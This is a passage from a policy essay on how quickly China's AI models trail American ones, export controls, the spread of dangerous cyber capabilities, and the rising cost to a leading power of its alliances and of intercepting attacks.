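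R1 is an open-weight model, meaning that anyone can download its weights. Most Chinese labs release models this way, according to *Two Loops* (Luong 2026), and users had made more than 100,000 derivatives of Alibaba's Qwen models by March 2026. A lab that is behind has good reason to give its models away, because it could not charge as much for them as the leader can for its own, and free copies limit what the leader can charge. The United States can stop its own companies from publishing their models, but its export controls cannot stop a Chinese lab from giving away its own. No one can take back a released model, because users keep their copies, and they can also remove the safeguards.

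Staff who change employers take with them tacit knowledge that documents leave out. In December 2025 Reuters reported that former ASML engineers had helped build a prototype extreme ultraviolet lithography machine in Shenzhen. It generated extreme ultraviolet light but had not yet made a working chip. If it eventually makes one, a few experienced people will have done more to get around the ban on ASML's machines than smuggling could.

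Criminal law can punish people who take files with them. In January 2026 an American jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of stealing trade secrets about the company's AI chips and data centres. The law can do little about what an engineer remembers. Visa restrictions could reduce how much of that knowledge reaches rivals, but a government that shut out Chinese researchers would also lose many of the people who produce it. MacroPolo, the Paulson Institute's think tank, found that about as many of the leading AI researchers at American institutions in 2022 had taken their first degree in China as in the United States.

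### How far behind China is

Together, these channels have kept Chinese models within months of American ones. The exact number depends on who measures it and how.

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) treats models as students and test tasks as exam questions. It estimates an ability θ for each model and a difficulty δ for each task, so that the model's chance of success is

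p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

A Chinese model's lag can be measured as the time between its release and when an American model first reached the same ability. Using this measure, CAISI (2026) found that DeepSeek V4 Pro, released in April 2026, was about level with OpenAI's GPT-5, released eight months earlier. DeepSeek's own results implied a lag of only two months.

The difference comes mainly from the choice of tests. On a public mathematics contest, V4 Pro scored 96 percent, the same as the newer GPT-5.5. On a test in which models had to rewrite programs in another language, V4 Pro scored 44 percent and GPT-5.5 scored 78 percent. CAISI had chosen its tests in advance and kept this one secret, so no developer could have trained on it. Public tests probably understate how far weaker models trail the leaders, because developers can prepare for them and because the best models all score near the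 maximum.

The gap was smaller for GLM-5.2, which the Beijing company Zhipu, also called Z.ai, released in June. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) rated it level overall with a GPT model from December 2025, six months earlier. On cyber tasks, which involve finding and exploiting weaknesses in software, it matched a Claude model from February, four months earlier.

Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) ran its own cyber tests. Its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that the best open-weight models trailed the frontier by four to seven months, compared with six to ten for most of 2025. The seven-month figure comes from simulated attacks on whole networks, which require dozens of steps in order. The open-weight model GLM-5.2 did worse on these than on short tasks, though UK AISI considers the network results weaker evidence because it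 ran fewer of those tests.

The research group Epoch AI combines many tests into a single index. Edwards and Emberson (2026), in *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months*, report that open-weight models trail by four months on average, up slightly from the three months Epoch found in October 2025. Epoch AI also finds that Chinese models of every kind have lagged by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14 months. *How far behind is open-source AI?*, an independent tally by yaroslavvb based on another index, shows the largest fall in the lag, from nearly ten months in December 2024.

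| Source | Comparison | Earlier lag | Lag in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI | Best Chinese models, overall | About 8 months on trend | 8 months in April, 6 in June |
| UK AISI | Open-weight models, cyber tasks | 6–10 months in 2025 | 4–7 months |
| Edwards and Emberson | Open-weight models, overall | 3 months in October 2025 | 4 months |
| yaroslavvb | Open-weight models, overall | 9.8 months in December 2024 | 2.2–3.4 months |

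The lag has probably shrunk since 2024, but most of that change had happened by late 2025. Whether it has grown or shrunk since then depends on the measure.

News reports often give the gap as a percentage, which is harder to interpret. Caixin Global's *US and China Reach Near Parity in AI Model Performance* (2026) cites a gap of 2.7 percent from Stanford's annual AI Index. Bloomberg Intelligence put it at 6 percent in June, down from an average of 10 to 15 percent over the previous year, and China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put it at about 3 percent in October. Such percentages depend on the scale. CAISI rated GPT-5.5 at 1,260 and DeepSeek V4 Pro at 800, which is 37 percent lower. Adding 1,000 points to both ratings would shrink the gap to 20 percent without any change in the models. The ratings mean that GPT-5.5 has about 14 times V4 Pro's odds of solving a given task,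 so if V4 Pro has an even chance, GPT-5.5 succeeds about 93 percent of the time.

As scaling01 explains in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, labs release models at intervals, so a lag measured in months also depends on whether one compares a Chinese model with the next stronger American model, the next weaker one, or a smooth trend. All these figures cover only models that outsiders can test. American labs have stronger models that they have not released, so the true lag is longer unless Chinese labs hold back as much.

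The effect of the new rule on rented chips depends partly on how often labs release models. If a lab releases a model every six months, each four months behind the frontier on release day, its lag grows from four months to ten before the next release and averages seven. If it releases only once a year, its lag grows to 16 months and averages ten, even though each new model is as close to the frontier as before. Moonshot's expected delay could widen the gap considerably. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, reports that Chinese models could end up as much as nine months behind.

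### When a rival gets a dangerous ability

A country can lead in AI for years even if its rivals match each new capability within months. By Epoch AI's measure, every model at the frontier since 2023 has been American, so China has never closed the gap. But when a capability is dangerous in itself, how soon rivals reach it matters more than who is ahead. The Soviet atomic bomb of 1949 changed America's position even though the United States went on to build better bombs.

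In April 2026 Anthropic decided that its Mythos Preview model was too dangerous for general release because it was so good at breaking into software. In July CAISI published the results of a test in which models tried to exploit 41 known flaws in the software that runs web programs in Google's Chrome browser. Mythos Preview scored 57 percent and GLM-5.2 scored 21 percent. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that Moonshot's Kimi K3, released the same month, also performed well below the newest frontier models.

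This advantage soon disappeared. In September, an American developer reported that Zhipu's newest open-weight model could build complete exploits about as well as Mythos Preview, according to a joint report by the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House's China committee. Anyone with enough computing power could download and run a model with the ability that Anthropic had withheld from the public five months earlier. According to the same report, removing the model's safeguards costs a few thousand dollars. The comparison comes from a single developer and covers one skill, so it does not show that Zhipu had caught up overall.

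One company's restraint could not have kept the ability exclusive for long. OpenAI began selling GPT-5.5 in the same month. In CAISI's tests, it was weaker than Mythos Preview at exploiting the browser flaws but did slightly better on a set of hacking puzzles. CAISI had switched off some of the safeguards that ordinary customers face, so the public version was less useful to an attacker than the one tested. Even so, keeping a capability from rivals requires every company that has it, at home and abroad, to withhold it.

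A five-month lag can still be valuable if defenders use it to prepare. UK AISI says people with access to the best closed models can use that time to find and fix weaknesses before attackers get similar tools. But attackers do not always need the latest model. In late September and early October 2026, someone broke into several of South Korea's largest banks and other financial institutions. The committee cites public reports that the attacker used an open-source Chinese hacking tool running on a DeepSeek model.

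### Selling or withholding

Exports of chips and AI services bring in revenue, some of which pays for the next generation of technology. They also give allies a reason to build on the leader's systems, and they keep rivals dependent on its suppliers. But every sale gives the buyer something to learn from or compute with. The United States tightened its chip controls several times after 2022. In December 2025, however, President Trump said he would let Nvidia sell its H200, a powerful but no longer leading chip, to approved Chinese customers if the US government received a quarter of the revenue.

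Refusing to sell protects the lead at first, but it gives the rival's own manufacturers a captive market. Whether China's manufacturers can take advantage of this depends largely on how many chips they can make. In 2024 Aschenbrenner noted that SMIC, China's main chipmaker, could make 7-nanometre chips, the same generation as Nvidia's A100 from 2020. He estimated that a Huawei chip made this way delivered a third to a half of the performance per dollar of Nvidia's equivalent. He thought this was good enough, since China could spend more and build power stations faster. Quantity was a more pressing problem. In June 2025 Jeffrey Kessler, the American official in charge of export controls, told Congress that Huawei could make no more than 200,000 advanced AI chips that year, while Nvidia was selling millions.

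Moonshot's forecast is more recent evidence. Losing rented Nvidia chips would not double the time between its releases if Chinese chips were already a good substitute. China has therefore not escaped the chip controls four years after they began, though it has been trying to. According to the House Select Committee on China, Beijing wants to control the "full AI stack", from chip production to finished applications.

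Whether withholding chips preserves a larger lead than selling them depends largely on how long the rival takes to make good chips of its own. Suppose that refusing to sell keeps a rival eight months behind for five years, after which its own chips are good enough to cut the lag to two months. Selling would keep it five months behind throughout. Withholding gives the larger average lead over the first five years, but the averages are equal after ten years, and selling gives the larger one after that. This example is invented and leaves out revenue from sales, but it illustrates why people who agree on the facts may disagree about the policy. Someone who expects AI to transform the world within five years has little reason to care about the lead in year ten. RAND has simulated similar denial policies in a formal model.

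A leader can improve these terms by selling chips while withholding the machines that make them. The rival then has less reason to develop substitutes and more difficulty doing so. This is probably the best argument for treating chips and machines separately, although the Shenzhen prototype suggests that rivals will eventually have the machines too.

Kritik Bakis' *Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) argues that the right policy depends on why it is easy for rivals to catch up. If China builds its own supply of good chips, controls on American chips become almost useless, and the two countries will compete mainly to supply other countries. If China catches up through distillation, theft or the spread of know-how, chip controls still give the United States more time.

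Withholding AI models can also push users towards China, which offers an alternative. The House Homeland Security Committee found that American companies use Chinese open-weight models because they are cheap, adaptable and nearly as good as the leading ones. The committee compares them to telecoms equipment from Huawei and ZTE, which Congress had to fund a $5 billion programme to remove. Williams (2026), in *China’s Open-Weight Challenge to U.S. AI Leadership*, suggests that the American bet on frontier models may be losing ground to these cheaper ones. UK AISI found that, on tasks both models reliably solved, DeepSeek V4 Pro cost 28 cents per task, compared with $12.50 for a Claude model released five months earlier.

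China faces the same choice. Its government wants foreigners to depend on Chinese models, and developers have sold at prices that leave them with heavy losses. But some new licences require large commercial users to negotiate terms, and Beijing has reportedly considered restricting foreign access to its most advanced models. If it restricted access, the best open-weight models might fall further behind the frontier, and other countries would lose their cheapest way to keep up.

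### Whether followers can keep up

The record since 2023 favours the view that rivals can follow quickly. Chinese labs have stayed within 14 months of the frontier, and usually much closer, despite controls on a key input that were meant to hold them back. Their progress does not depend on one exceptional company. Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, contrasts America's three leading frontier labs with dozens of strong Chinese developers. A control that cripples one Chinese developer leaves the others in place, and because many release their model weights, each can build on the others' work.

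Skeptics can argue that Chinese labs may follow American ones closely without overtaking them. Chinese labs appear to do better on public tests than on unfamiliar ones, and some of their progress depends on access to American models and chips, which the United States is now trying to cut off. If the crackdown on distillation and the rule on rented chips both work, the next two years will be harder for Chinese labs than the last two. The United States has never applied its controls this widely at once, so their past record may understate how effective they can be.

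The lag could also matter much more than it does now. If AI made research ten times faster, a six-month lead would equal five years of progress at the old pace. In the discussion of Davidson's essay, his critic argued that copying would not speed up as much, because foreign engineers would still take months to dissect a product, which would be obsolete by the time they finished. Davidson replied that the followers would have capable AIs too, and that copiers start with more clues than inventors do. They largely agreed that a follower with similar AI could copy almost as fast as the leader invented, but that one without it could not. Between these extremes, much depends on whether the leader lets foreigners use its best models for research. A rival that expected to be shut out might also try to sabotage the leader's AI projects before the lead grew.

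On present evidence, controls slow the spread of AI but do not stop it, as Gilpin would have expected. They delay rivals by months, and the leader benefits only if it keeps developing new capabilities. The delay may be enough to keep it ahead, but its rivals continue to acquire the capabilities it had half a year earlier, often at a lower price, and it has to pay for defences against capabilities it developed first.

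## Why dominance grows more expensive

Defending against rivals' new capabilities adds to a leading state's protection costs. Gilpin expected these costs to grow faster than the state's income because weapons and soldiers become more expensive, rivals grow stronger, and allies leave the leader to pay.

### Weapons, soldiers and rivals

Adam Smith was perhaps the first to observe that military spending rises ever faster as a civilisation ages. Later writers called this the "law of the increasing cost of war". Gilpin adopts it because the most effective weapons of each generation tend to cost more than the ones they replace. Kennedy gives an example in *The United States*, a section of his 1987 book. In its first term, the Reagan administration spent over 75 percent more on new aircraft than the Carter administration had, but bought only 9 percent more planes, so each plane cost about 60 percent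 more. Inflation probably accounts for some of the increase, and the newer planes were more capable. But if rivals are improving their planes too, the leader pays more just to keep the same lead.

Soldiers also cost more in a rich society, because young people have better alternatives to military service. Rome ended up hiring mercenaries to guard its frontiers. Gilpin expected the quality of recruits to fall as well, and wrote that the American forces of his day relied increasingly on the less educated. That trend didn't last, and in most years since the mid-1980s about nine in ten American recruits or more have finished high school. His claim about cost is sounder, but it depends on recruits demanding a growing premium over civilian pay. If military pay merely keeps pace with civilian wages, keeping the same proportion of the population in uniform takes about the same share of national income.

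Rivals can raise the leader's costs by becoming stronger or more numerous, even if the prices of weapons and soldiers stay the same. Gilpin quotes a comparison by the political scientists Harold and Margaret Sprout. In the 1860s, at the height of its power, Britain spent less than £30 million a year on its armed forces. Adjusted for inflation, the United States spent 50 to 100 times as much each year in the 1950s and early 1960s, for influence that the Sprouts judged to be no greater than Britain's and possibly smaller.

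These figures exaggerate the difference in burden, because the American economy of the 1950s was many times larger than the British economy of the 1860s. Britain's £30 million was roughly 3 or 4 percent of its national income, while the United States spent about 10 percent under President Eisenhower and 9 percent under President Kennedy, perhaps three times Britain's share. The British figure also leaves out the Indian Army, which Indian taxpayers paid for. The remaining difference is large, and the most likely reason is that mid-Victorian Britain had no rival comparable to the Soviet Union.

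### Allies who pay less than their share

Olson and Zeckhauser (1966), in *An Economic Theory of Alliances*, concluded that an alliance will spend too little on defence overall and that its larger members will pay more than their proportional share. They supported this with data from NATO and the United Nations.

*Burden Sharing in Alliances*, a set of University of Warwick lecture notes, models the problem with two countries. In its example, defending a region costs 10 and is worth 8 to each country. If they split the cost, each comes out 3 ahead. But each would do better still if the other paid for everything, and neither will pay 10 alone for something worth 8, so the region may go undefended. If one of them is a hegemon that values the region at 15, it will pay the full 10 rather than lose the region. The smaller ally knows this, so it pays nothing and still gets its 8.

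In this account, allies pay too little because they are small, not necessarily because they are ungrateful or lazy. Zeckhauser later recalled the main finding as showing that the United States was getting as much help as it should have expected. He compared the United States to Saudi Arabia, the largest producer in the oil cartel OPEC, which had to cut output disproportionately to keep prices up for all the members. Gilpin finds the same quarrel in Britain's attempt to make its American colonists pay for their defence against the French. During the Cold War, both Americans and Russians complained about their allies.

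Kennedy reports that Europeans in the 1980s replied that countries with conscription bore a social burden that did not appear in their defence budgets. They also replied that the United States would probably have had to spend even more if Western Europe had come under Soviet influence.

Free-riding also depends on how sure allies are that the leader will defend them. According to the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, European NATO members spent $559 billion on their armed forces in 2025, and their spending rose faster than in any year since 1953. The institute attributes the increase to Europe's pursuit of self-reliance and to American pressure. A leader can therefore shift some of the burden to its allies, but perhaps only by making them doubt its protection. Allies who can defend themselves may have less reason to follow its lead.

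### How leaders have paid

A state can bear rising costs for longer if it makes others pay. Ancient empires lived partly on tribute, and some modern wars made a profit. *Understretch*, a chapter of Niall Ferguson's 2001 book *The Cash Nexus*, collects examples. After defeating France in 1871, Germany imposed an indemnity of 5 billion francs, four times Prussia's defence budget for the previous year. But such profits were unusual even then, and they shrank as wars grew more expensive. The victors of the First World War spent at least $58 billion fighting it and received at most $4.5 billion from Germany.

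Modern hegemons have relied more on trade and finance. In Gilpin's account, the United States paid for the early Cold War out of its trade surplus and the gold it had accumulated by 1945. By 1959 the surplus no longer covered its foreign spending. During the 1960s it increasingly paid by printing dollars, which other countries had to accept under the fixed exchange rates of the time. In effect, America's allies were lending it part of the cost of their own defense. The arrangement broke down in 1971, and Gilpin blames it for some of the inflation that followed. But the dollar kept its international role. Kennedy once thought the dollar might be America's weak point, but now finds it remarkably persistent.

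### Commitments that outlast the power behind them

Kennedy's theory of imperial overstretch describes how these costs build up over time. A state takes on most of its commitments when its share of the world's wealth is near its peak. That share shrinks as other countries grow, but the state keeps its commitments because giving one up looks riskier than keeping it. It then spends more on arms at the expense of investment, and Gilpin's downward spiral begins. High military spending can also damage an economy through taxes. According to Gilpin, the seventeenth-century Dutch taxed land to pay for fleets and armies, which raised food prices. Workers then demanded higher wages, which made Dutch goods less competitive.

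Habsburg Spain is one of Kennedy's main examples in *The Rise and Fall of the Great Powers*. He estimates that about a quarter of Europe's people lived under Habsburg rule. The dynasty could draw on taxes from Castile, the trading wealth of Italy and the Low Countries, loans from Europe's leading bankers, and silver from the Americas. Spanish infantry was the most effective in Europe until the middle of the Thirty Years War. Yet by 1659, after 140 years of frequent war, Habsburg predominance was over.

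War became much more expensive under the Spanish Habsburgs. Before 1529 no state seems to have fielded more than 30,000 men in the struggle for Italy. By 1552 Charles V was paying for about 150,000, and in 1625 Philip IV boasted of 300,000. Revenue tripled under Charles and more than quadrupled under his son Philip II, but spending grew faster. Charles left debts of about 20 million ducats. Philip II suspended payments to his creditors several times and still left debts of 100 million when he died in 1598, with interest taking about two-thirds of revenue.

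The most expensive front was the Netherlands, where Spain fought Dutch rebels for most of eighty years. Between 1566 and 1654 it sent at least 218 million ducats there, while the crown received 121 million from the Americas. Castile's parliament asked why the king did not let the heretics go. According to Kennedy's *The Rise and Fall of the Great Powers*, the government believed that France or the Dutch would gain whatever Spain gave up, and that the war kept enemies busy far from Spain. In 1635 Philip's advisers also argued that a serious defeat in Lombardy, the Netherlands or Germany would bring down the rest of the empire. Spain could not test this claim without risking the empire, so it kept paying for the war.

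The burden fell mainly on Castile, with its six million people, because other parts of the empire could refuse new taxes or spent what they raised on their own defence. Castile's landowners voted for taxes from which they were exempt, and the taxes on sales, food and wool exports hurt trade and the poor. The crown also sold interest-bearing bonds, which attracted money that might have gone into trade and industry. The theory of overstretch depends on this link between military spending and investment.

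Kennedy counts bad economic policy as a separate cause of Spain's failure, and it is hard to say how much each cause contributed. France had many of the same problems. Both countries declared bankruptcy in 1557, and in 1643 the French government spent almost twice its income. But France had about twice Spain's population and had periods of peace in which to recover, while Spain went straight from one enemy to the next. Spain is a good example of a state with more commitments than it could afford, but a weaker example of commitments outlasting the growth that paid for them. This is because the Habsburgs had inherited many of their territories through marriage, and Castile had never led Europe's economy as Britain and the United States later led the world's.

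The United States fits that part of the theory better. In 1987 Kennedy wrote that it had roughly the same military obligations as 25 years earlier, when its shares of world output and military spending were much larger. In 1985 it had 520,000 service members abroad, more than the British Empire had ever kept overseas in peacetime. It was spending about 7 percent of its output on defence, while Japan spent far less and could put more money and engineers into civilian industry. Kennedy thought that spending too little on arms would leave the United States feeling vulnerable everywhere, while spending too much would weaken its economy and so make it less secure in the long run.

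He estimated that the United States' size, population and resources would naturally give it 16 to 18 percent of the world's wealth and power, compared with 40 percent or more in 1945. He answered "no" to the question of whether it could preserve its existing position. But he expected a gradual relative decline that good leaders could manage, and thought the country would remain a very important power. He also pointed out that it was unlikely to have to defend all its interests at once or without allies.

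### A leader and a faster-growing challenger

A simple example can show how quickly a rival's growth raises the leader's costs. Suppose that the leader has an output of 100, which grows by 2 percent a year. The challenger has an output of 50, which grows by 5 percent, and it spends 4 percent of its output on arms. The leader has to defend distant allies as well as itself, so it needs to spend 1.5 times as much as the challenger. Its military burden, as a share of its output, is

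burden = m × a × (challenger's output ÷ leader's output)

Here m is the margin the leader needs, 1.5, and a is the challenger's arms spending as a share of its output, 4 percent. At first the challenger's output is half the leader's, so the burden is 1.5 × 4 percent × 0.5, or 3 percent. After 20 years the challenger's output is about 133 and the leader's about 149, which raises the burden to about 5.4 percent. The challenger's economy overtakes the leader's after about 24 years, and from then on the leader must spend more than 6 percent of its output on arms.

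The burden in this example rises because the challenger is growing faster, and it would keep rising as long as that continued, even without waste, more expensive weapons or allies who contribute too little. The table shows how AI would change the burden under different assumptions about who benefits.

| Effect of AI on yearly growth | Leader's growth | Challenger's growth | Leader's burden after 20 years |
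|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2% | 5% | 5.4% |
| Adds 3 points to both | 5% | 8% | 5.3% |
| Adds 3 points to the leader only | 5% | 5% | 3.0% |
| Adds 4 points to the leader only | 6% | 5% | 2.5% |

If AI adds three percentage points to both countries' growth, the leader's burden after 20 years is almost as high as it would have been without AI. Getting the benefit first hardly changes this. In April 2026, the American government's testers estimated that Chinese models were about eight months behind. If the challenger's growth rises eight months after the leader's, the burden reaches 5.2 percent instead of 5.3. But after paying for defence, the leader would have nearly 80 percent more output left than it would have had without AI, so its citizens might find a burden of 5 percent easier to accept.

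If m and a stay fixed, only a change in relative growth can stop the rise. Automation, perhaps through drones or missile defence, might lower m, but a single reduction would only delay the rise.

### How the theory has fared

Some of the evidence against rising protection costs comes from Gilpin himself, who concedes that military power has taken a smaller share of national income in modern times than in the past, and that Britain and the United States paid relatively less for their dominance than earlier leaders had. He credits more effective weapons and the security that first Britain and then the United States provided for most other states. In a footnote he suggests that the destructiveness of modern weapons may have made protection cheaper. If so, nuclear deterrence may have lowered protection costs for the leading states, as some people now hope AI will. Gilpin still expected sharp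 conflict over military budgets, because people's demands for welfare were rising too.

The American burden then kept falling, from about 10 percent of output in the 1950s to about 7 percent in the mid-1980s and, by Ferguson's figures, 3.4 percent in 1997. SIPRI (2026) puts US military spending in 2025 at $954 billion, or about 3 percent of output. A theory in which the leader's protection costs always grow faster than its income cannot explain this decline. The formula above explains it better because it ties the leader's costs to its rivals' growth. The Soviet economy stagnated in the 1980s and collapsed in the 1990s, so the United States could spend a smaller share of its income and still increase its lead.

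Kennedy's critics say that overstretch brought down the Soviet Union, when he had warned about the United States. But he had also written that America's problems were probably nowhere near as great as the Soviet Union's, though he did not expect the Soviet collapse to come so soon. The Soviet Union had tried to match a much larger economy, and most Western estimates put its military burden at at least twice America's. An arms race is harder on the smaller economy, so a leader can win one as long as its rival isn't growing faster.

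Nau (2001), in *Why ‘The Rise and Fall of the Great Powers’ was wrong*, doubts that overstretch explains even the Soviet case. He points out that Russia kept declining after it had given up its empire and its war in Afghanistan. Decades of military spending could have done lasting damage, but central planning and a chaotic transition to markets are at least as likely to explain the continued decline. Nau also argues that the Soviet government fell because its citizens no longer accepted its right to use force, even though the military balance had changed little since 1970. The Soviet collapse is therefore weak evidence for Kennedy's mechanism.

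The American recovery challenges this argument more directly. Kennedy had warned that heavy military spending would slow the economy, but American output grew by an average of 4.3 percent a year from 1983 to 1989, while military spending was high. It grew by 3.6 percent a year from 1992 to 1999, while military spending was falling. Nau credits Reagan's economic policies for the first period, though some of that growth was a rebound from the deep recession of 1981–82. Ferguson thinks the second period may show the benefits of lower military spending. Two decades in one country cannot settle whether military spending slows growth, since so much else changed.

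Studies of many countries have not settled whether military spending slows growth, either. In the 1970s the economist Emile Benoit found that developing countries with larger military burdens tended to grow faster. In 2013 J. Paul Dunne and Nan Tian reviewed nearly 170 studies and found no consensus, although studies using post-Cold War data were more likely to find that military spending slowed growth. The effect is hard to isolate because fast growth lets governments spend more on arms, and because wars raise military spending while also harming economies in other ways.

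A rough calculation suggests the effect is modest at today's levels of spending. Suppose a country cuts its military budget from 7 percent of output to 1 percent, and a third of the saving goes into investments that return 10 percent a year. Growth rises by about 0.2 percentage points. Even if all the saving were invested this way, growth would rise by only 0.6 points, a fifth of the gap between the two countries in the earlier example. This calculation leaves out the scientists whom weapons research takes from civilian industry, as well as inventions such as the internet and satellite navigation that came out of military projects. Arms spending can probably worsen a relative decline, but it is unlikely to be the main reason a rich modern country falls behind.

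### Kennedy's critics and his replies

Some critics questioned whether the United States was declining. Nye (1988) argued that the answer depended on the starting year. The country had a third to two-fifths of world output in the 1950s and a little over a fifth in 1988. But the 1950s share was artificially high because the war had ruined its competitors, and the 1988 share was only a little lower than that of the 1930s. Kennedy largely agreed that the post-war share was abnormal, and treated the fall as a return to a more natural level. But he expected the fall to continue, while Nye thought much of it was over.

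Samuel Huntington saw predictions of American decline as a pattern of false alarms. He counted the mood of 1988 as the fifth wave of "declinism" since the 1950s, according to Contemporary Thinkers' *Samuel Huntington*. Robert Kagan makes a similar argument in Brookings' *Not Fade Away*, noting that the United States came out of the economic crises of the 1890s, 1930s and 1970s stronger relative to other powers than before. This record is a good reason to distrust predictions made during a recession, but it is weaker evidence about a rival that keeps growing faster for decades, as China has done.

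*Was Paul Kennedy Right?* (Porter, 2015) lists further objections from Nye and Huntington. They argued that defence spending need not drain the economy, that the United States attracts willing allies instead of exploiting subjects, and that Kennedy left too little room for choice and chance. Porter thinks the last objection is unfair, because Kennedy had mainly advised Americans to manage their decline well. He concludes that Kennedy was wrong about many things, including Japan, but right about the gradual loss of American dominance.

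Kennedy declined a chance to answer Nau in 2001 and suggested waiting another decade or so. In the meantime he had to revise his view of American power. Kagan recalls that in 2002 Kennedy called the gap between the United States and everyone else the largest in history. But the delay helped his case on China, which Nau had described as slowing to 3 or 4 percent growth and facing potentially crippling problems. By 2010 China had overtaken Japan to become the world's second-largest economy.

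In his 2023 essay, Kennedy argues that China's military spending is growing but is not depriving Chinese industry of resources, as Soviet spending did during the Cold War. He also expects American protection to shrink to a list of places that includes NATO's European members, Japan, Australia, Israel, South Korea and perhaps Taiwan. He doubts that choosing what to give up will be easy for the United States.

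His most recent views come from *Paul Kennedy in conversation on the rise of a new era*, an interview with Lay and Laderman after President Trump's return to office. He said that the United States, China and India would be far ahead of all other countries by 2050, and he thought the world had enough room for the three to avoid fighting. He saw American financial power as very large and uncontested, but noted widespread anxiety about the military uses of AI and about old, enormously expensive aircraft carriers that future submarines could sink. This is milder than his "no" of 1987, since he now expects the United States to remain one of three leading powers for decades.

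Kotkin (2026), in *Strategic Costs of US Global Success*, rejects the word "decline". He argues that the United States still has a dominant share of the world's wealth, military capacity and innovation, and that its success has spread power in ways that are hard to control. The disagreement is partly about measurement. Inkstick's *What Will the World After America as We Know It Look Like* cites International Monetary Fund figures for 2026, adjusted for price differences between countries, that put China at 20 percent of world output and the United States at 15 percent, slightly below the share Kennedy considered natural. At market exchange rates, the American share is still about a quarter.

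### What the United States pays now

Defence spending of 3 percent of GDP is low by Cold War standards, but this does not prove that the United States can afford all its commitments, because it may be spending less than they require. Ferguson argued in 2001 that the United States suffered from "understretch", meaning that it had the money to carry out its foreign policy but spent too little of it on its armed forces. Di Caro (2026), in *Paul Kennedy's Prophecy*, says that the war with Iran has revived the debate about overstretch, because the United States could not reopen the Strait of Hormuz or protect its Gulf bases from cheap drones despite an annual defence budget of nearly $1 trillion.

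The American lead in military spending is also narrowing. SIPRI estimates that China spent $336 billion in 2025, up 7.4 percent from 2024 after adjusting for inflation, while American spending fell by 7.5 percent. In one year, the United States went from spending about 3.3 times as much as China to 2.8 times as much. The American fall may not continue, since SIPRI attributes it mainly to Congress approving no new military aid for Ukraine, and in January 2026 President Trump called for a military budget of $1.5 trillion in 2027. Comparisons in dollars also understate China's forces, because China pays its soldiers and shipbuilders much less.

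If China's military spending kept growing by 7.4 percent a year for ten years, the United States would then have to spend about $1.95 trillion a year in today's money to keep the 2025 ratio between the two budgets. That would be a little over 5 percent of US output if the economy grew by 2 percent a year, close to the burden in the worked example. The United States could instead let the ratio fall and rely more on allies or nuclear deterrence. But China could also spend a larger share of its output on its armed forces, which SIPRI estimates is now less than 2 percent. Matching the US share would raise China's military budget by more than three-quarters without any further economic growth.

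## Whether automated defence would make dominance cheaper

A leading state might slow the rise in its protection costs by having machines do the work of soldiers, crews and analysts. Drones don't need the training, pay, medical care and pensions that soldiers do, and once the software to fly one drone exists, copying it to ten thousand others costs almost nothing. AI could also shorten the years it takes to design a weapon, speed up its production, and monitor more sensors along coasts, sea lanes and bases than any human staff could. The state might then keep its commitments with fewer people, or take on more with the same number.

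The American government has largely adopted this argument. Under President Trump's AI Action Plan, the armed forces must "aggressively adopt AI" to stay ahead, and Secretary of Defense Pete Hegseth has called for an "AI-first" force (Carnegie Endowment, 2026). Smaller states have similar hopes. According to the think tank Chatham House, governments expect military AI to make up for shortages of money and recruits. Carnegie doubts that the US military can transform itself soon, especially where AI has to work in physical machines.

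Military pay and benefits make up between a fifth and a quarter of the Pentagon's budget, so replacing half the troops with machines that cost nothing would cut the budget by only 10 to 12 percent. Larger savings would have to come from spending less on weapons.

### The price of stopping an attack

The cost-exchange ratio is what a defender spends to stop an attack, divided by what the attacker spends on it. For a single incoming weapon,

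cost-exchange ratio = (interceptor price × interceptors fired) ÷ price of the attacking weapon

If the ratio is above 1, the defender spends more than the attacker.

Much of the recent debate concerns the Shahed-136, an Iranian drone that flies into its target and explodes. According to Phenomenal World's *Drones Like Bicycles* (2026), it has fibreglass wings and an engine much like a small motorcycle's, and carries a 40-kilogram warhead up to 2,000 kilometres. Paul Scharre (2026), a military analyst at the Center for a New American Security, puts its price at $35,000 but mentions recent estimates of $7,000.

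The table shows the ratio for four American weapons that can shoot down a Shahed, assuming one shot is enough. The Patriot's price comes from Small Wars Journal (2026) and the last two prices from Scharre. The price of the AMRAAM, an air-to-air missile, comes from *Last Rounds?*, an analysis by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS).

| Interceptor | Price | Ratio if a Shahed costs $35,000 | Ratio if a Shahed costs $7,000 |
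|---|---|---|---|
| Patriot PAC-3 MSE | $3.9 million | 111 | 557 |
| AMRAAM | $1.03 million | 29 | 147 |
| Coyote | $125,000 | 3.6 | 18 |
| Merops | $15,000 | 0.4 | 2.1 |

Merops is itself a small drone. Whether it costs more or less than its target depends on which price for the Shahed is right.

CSIS found that American forces rarely fired Patriots at cheap drones in the 2026 war with Iran, although commentators usually compare the Shahed with the Patriot. The Gulf states may have fired Patriots at drones in the first days. The Americans and their partners did not have enough cheap interceptors, so they used guns on helicopters and planes, along with air-to-air missiles such as the AMRAAM.

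The defender has no cheap option against ballistic missiles, which are much faster, but these missiles also cost the attacker far more. JINSA's *Missile and Interceptor Cost Estimates During the U.S.-Israel-Iran War* (2025) estimates that the 574 medium-range missiles Iran fired at Israel in June 2025 cost between $1.1 billion and $6.6 billion, or about $2 million to $11.5 million each. Interceptors for the Terminal High Altitude Area Defense system (THAAD) cost about $12 million each, according to Congressional Budget Office (CBO) figures in ABC News' *Iran war costs $38 billion as CBO warns of higher inflation* (2026). Stopping a missile therefore costs about 1 to 6 times as much as the missile itself if one interceptor is enough, and twice that if the defender needs two.

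It is unclear whether these interceptors are getting more expensive in real terms. Cronkite News (2026) puts the price of a THAAD interceptor at $15.5 million, up 63 percent from $9.5 million in 2021. By CBO's lower figure, the price has risen about as fast as inflation.

Firing an interceptor makes sense if the damage it is likely to prevent is worth more than its price, whatever the attacker paid. A defender who spends more than the attacker is therefore not necessarily losing. JINSA, which promotes military cooperation between the United States and Israel, estimates that the interceptions of June 2025 prevented $15 billion in property damage, about ten times the interceptor cost implied by its figures.

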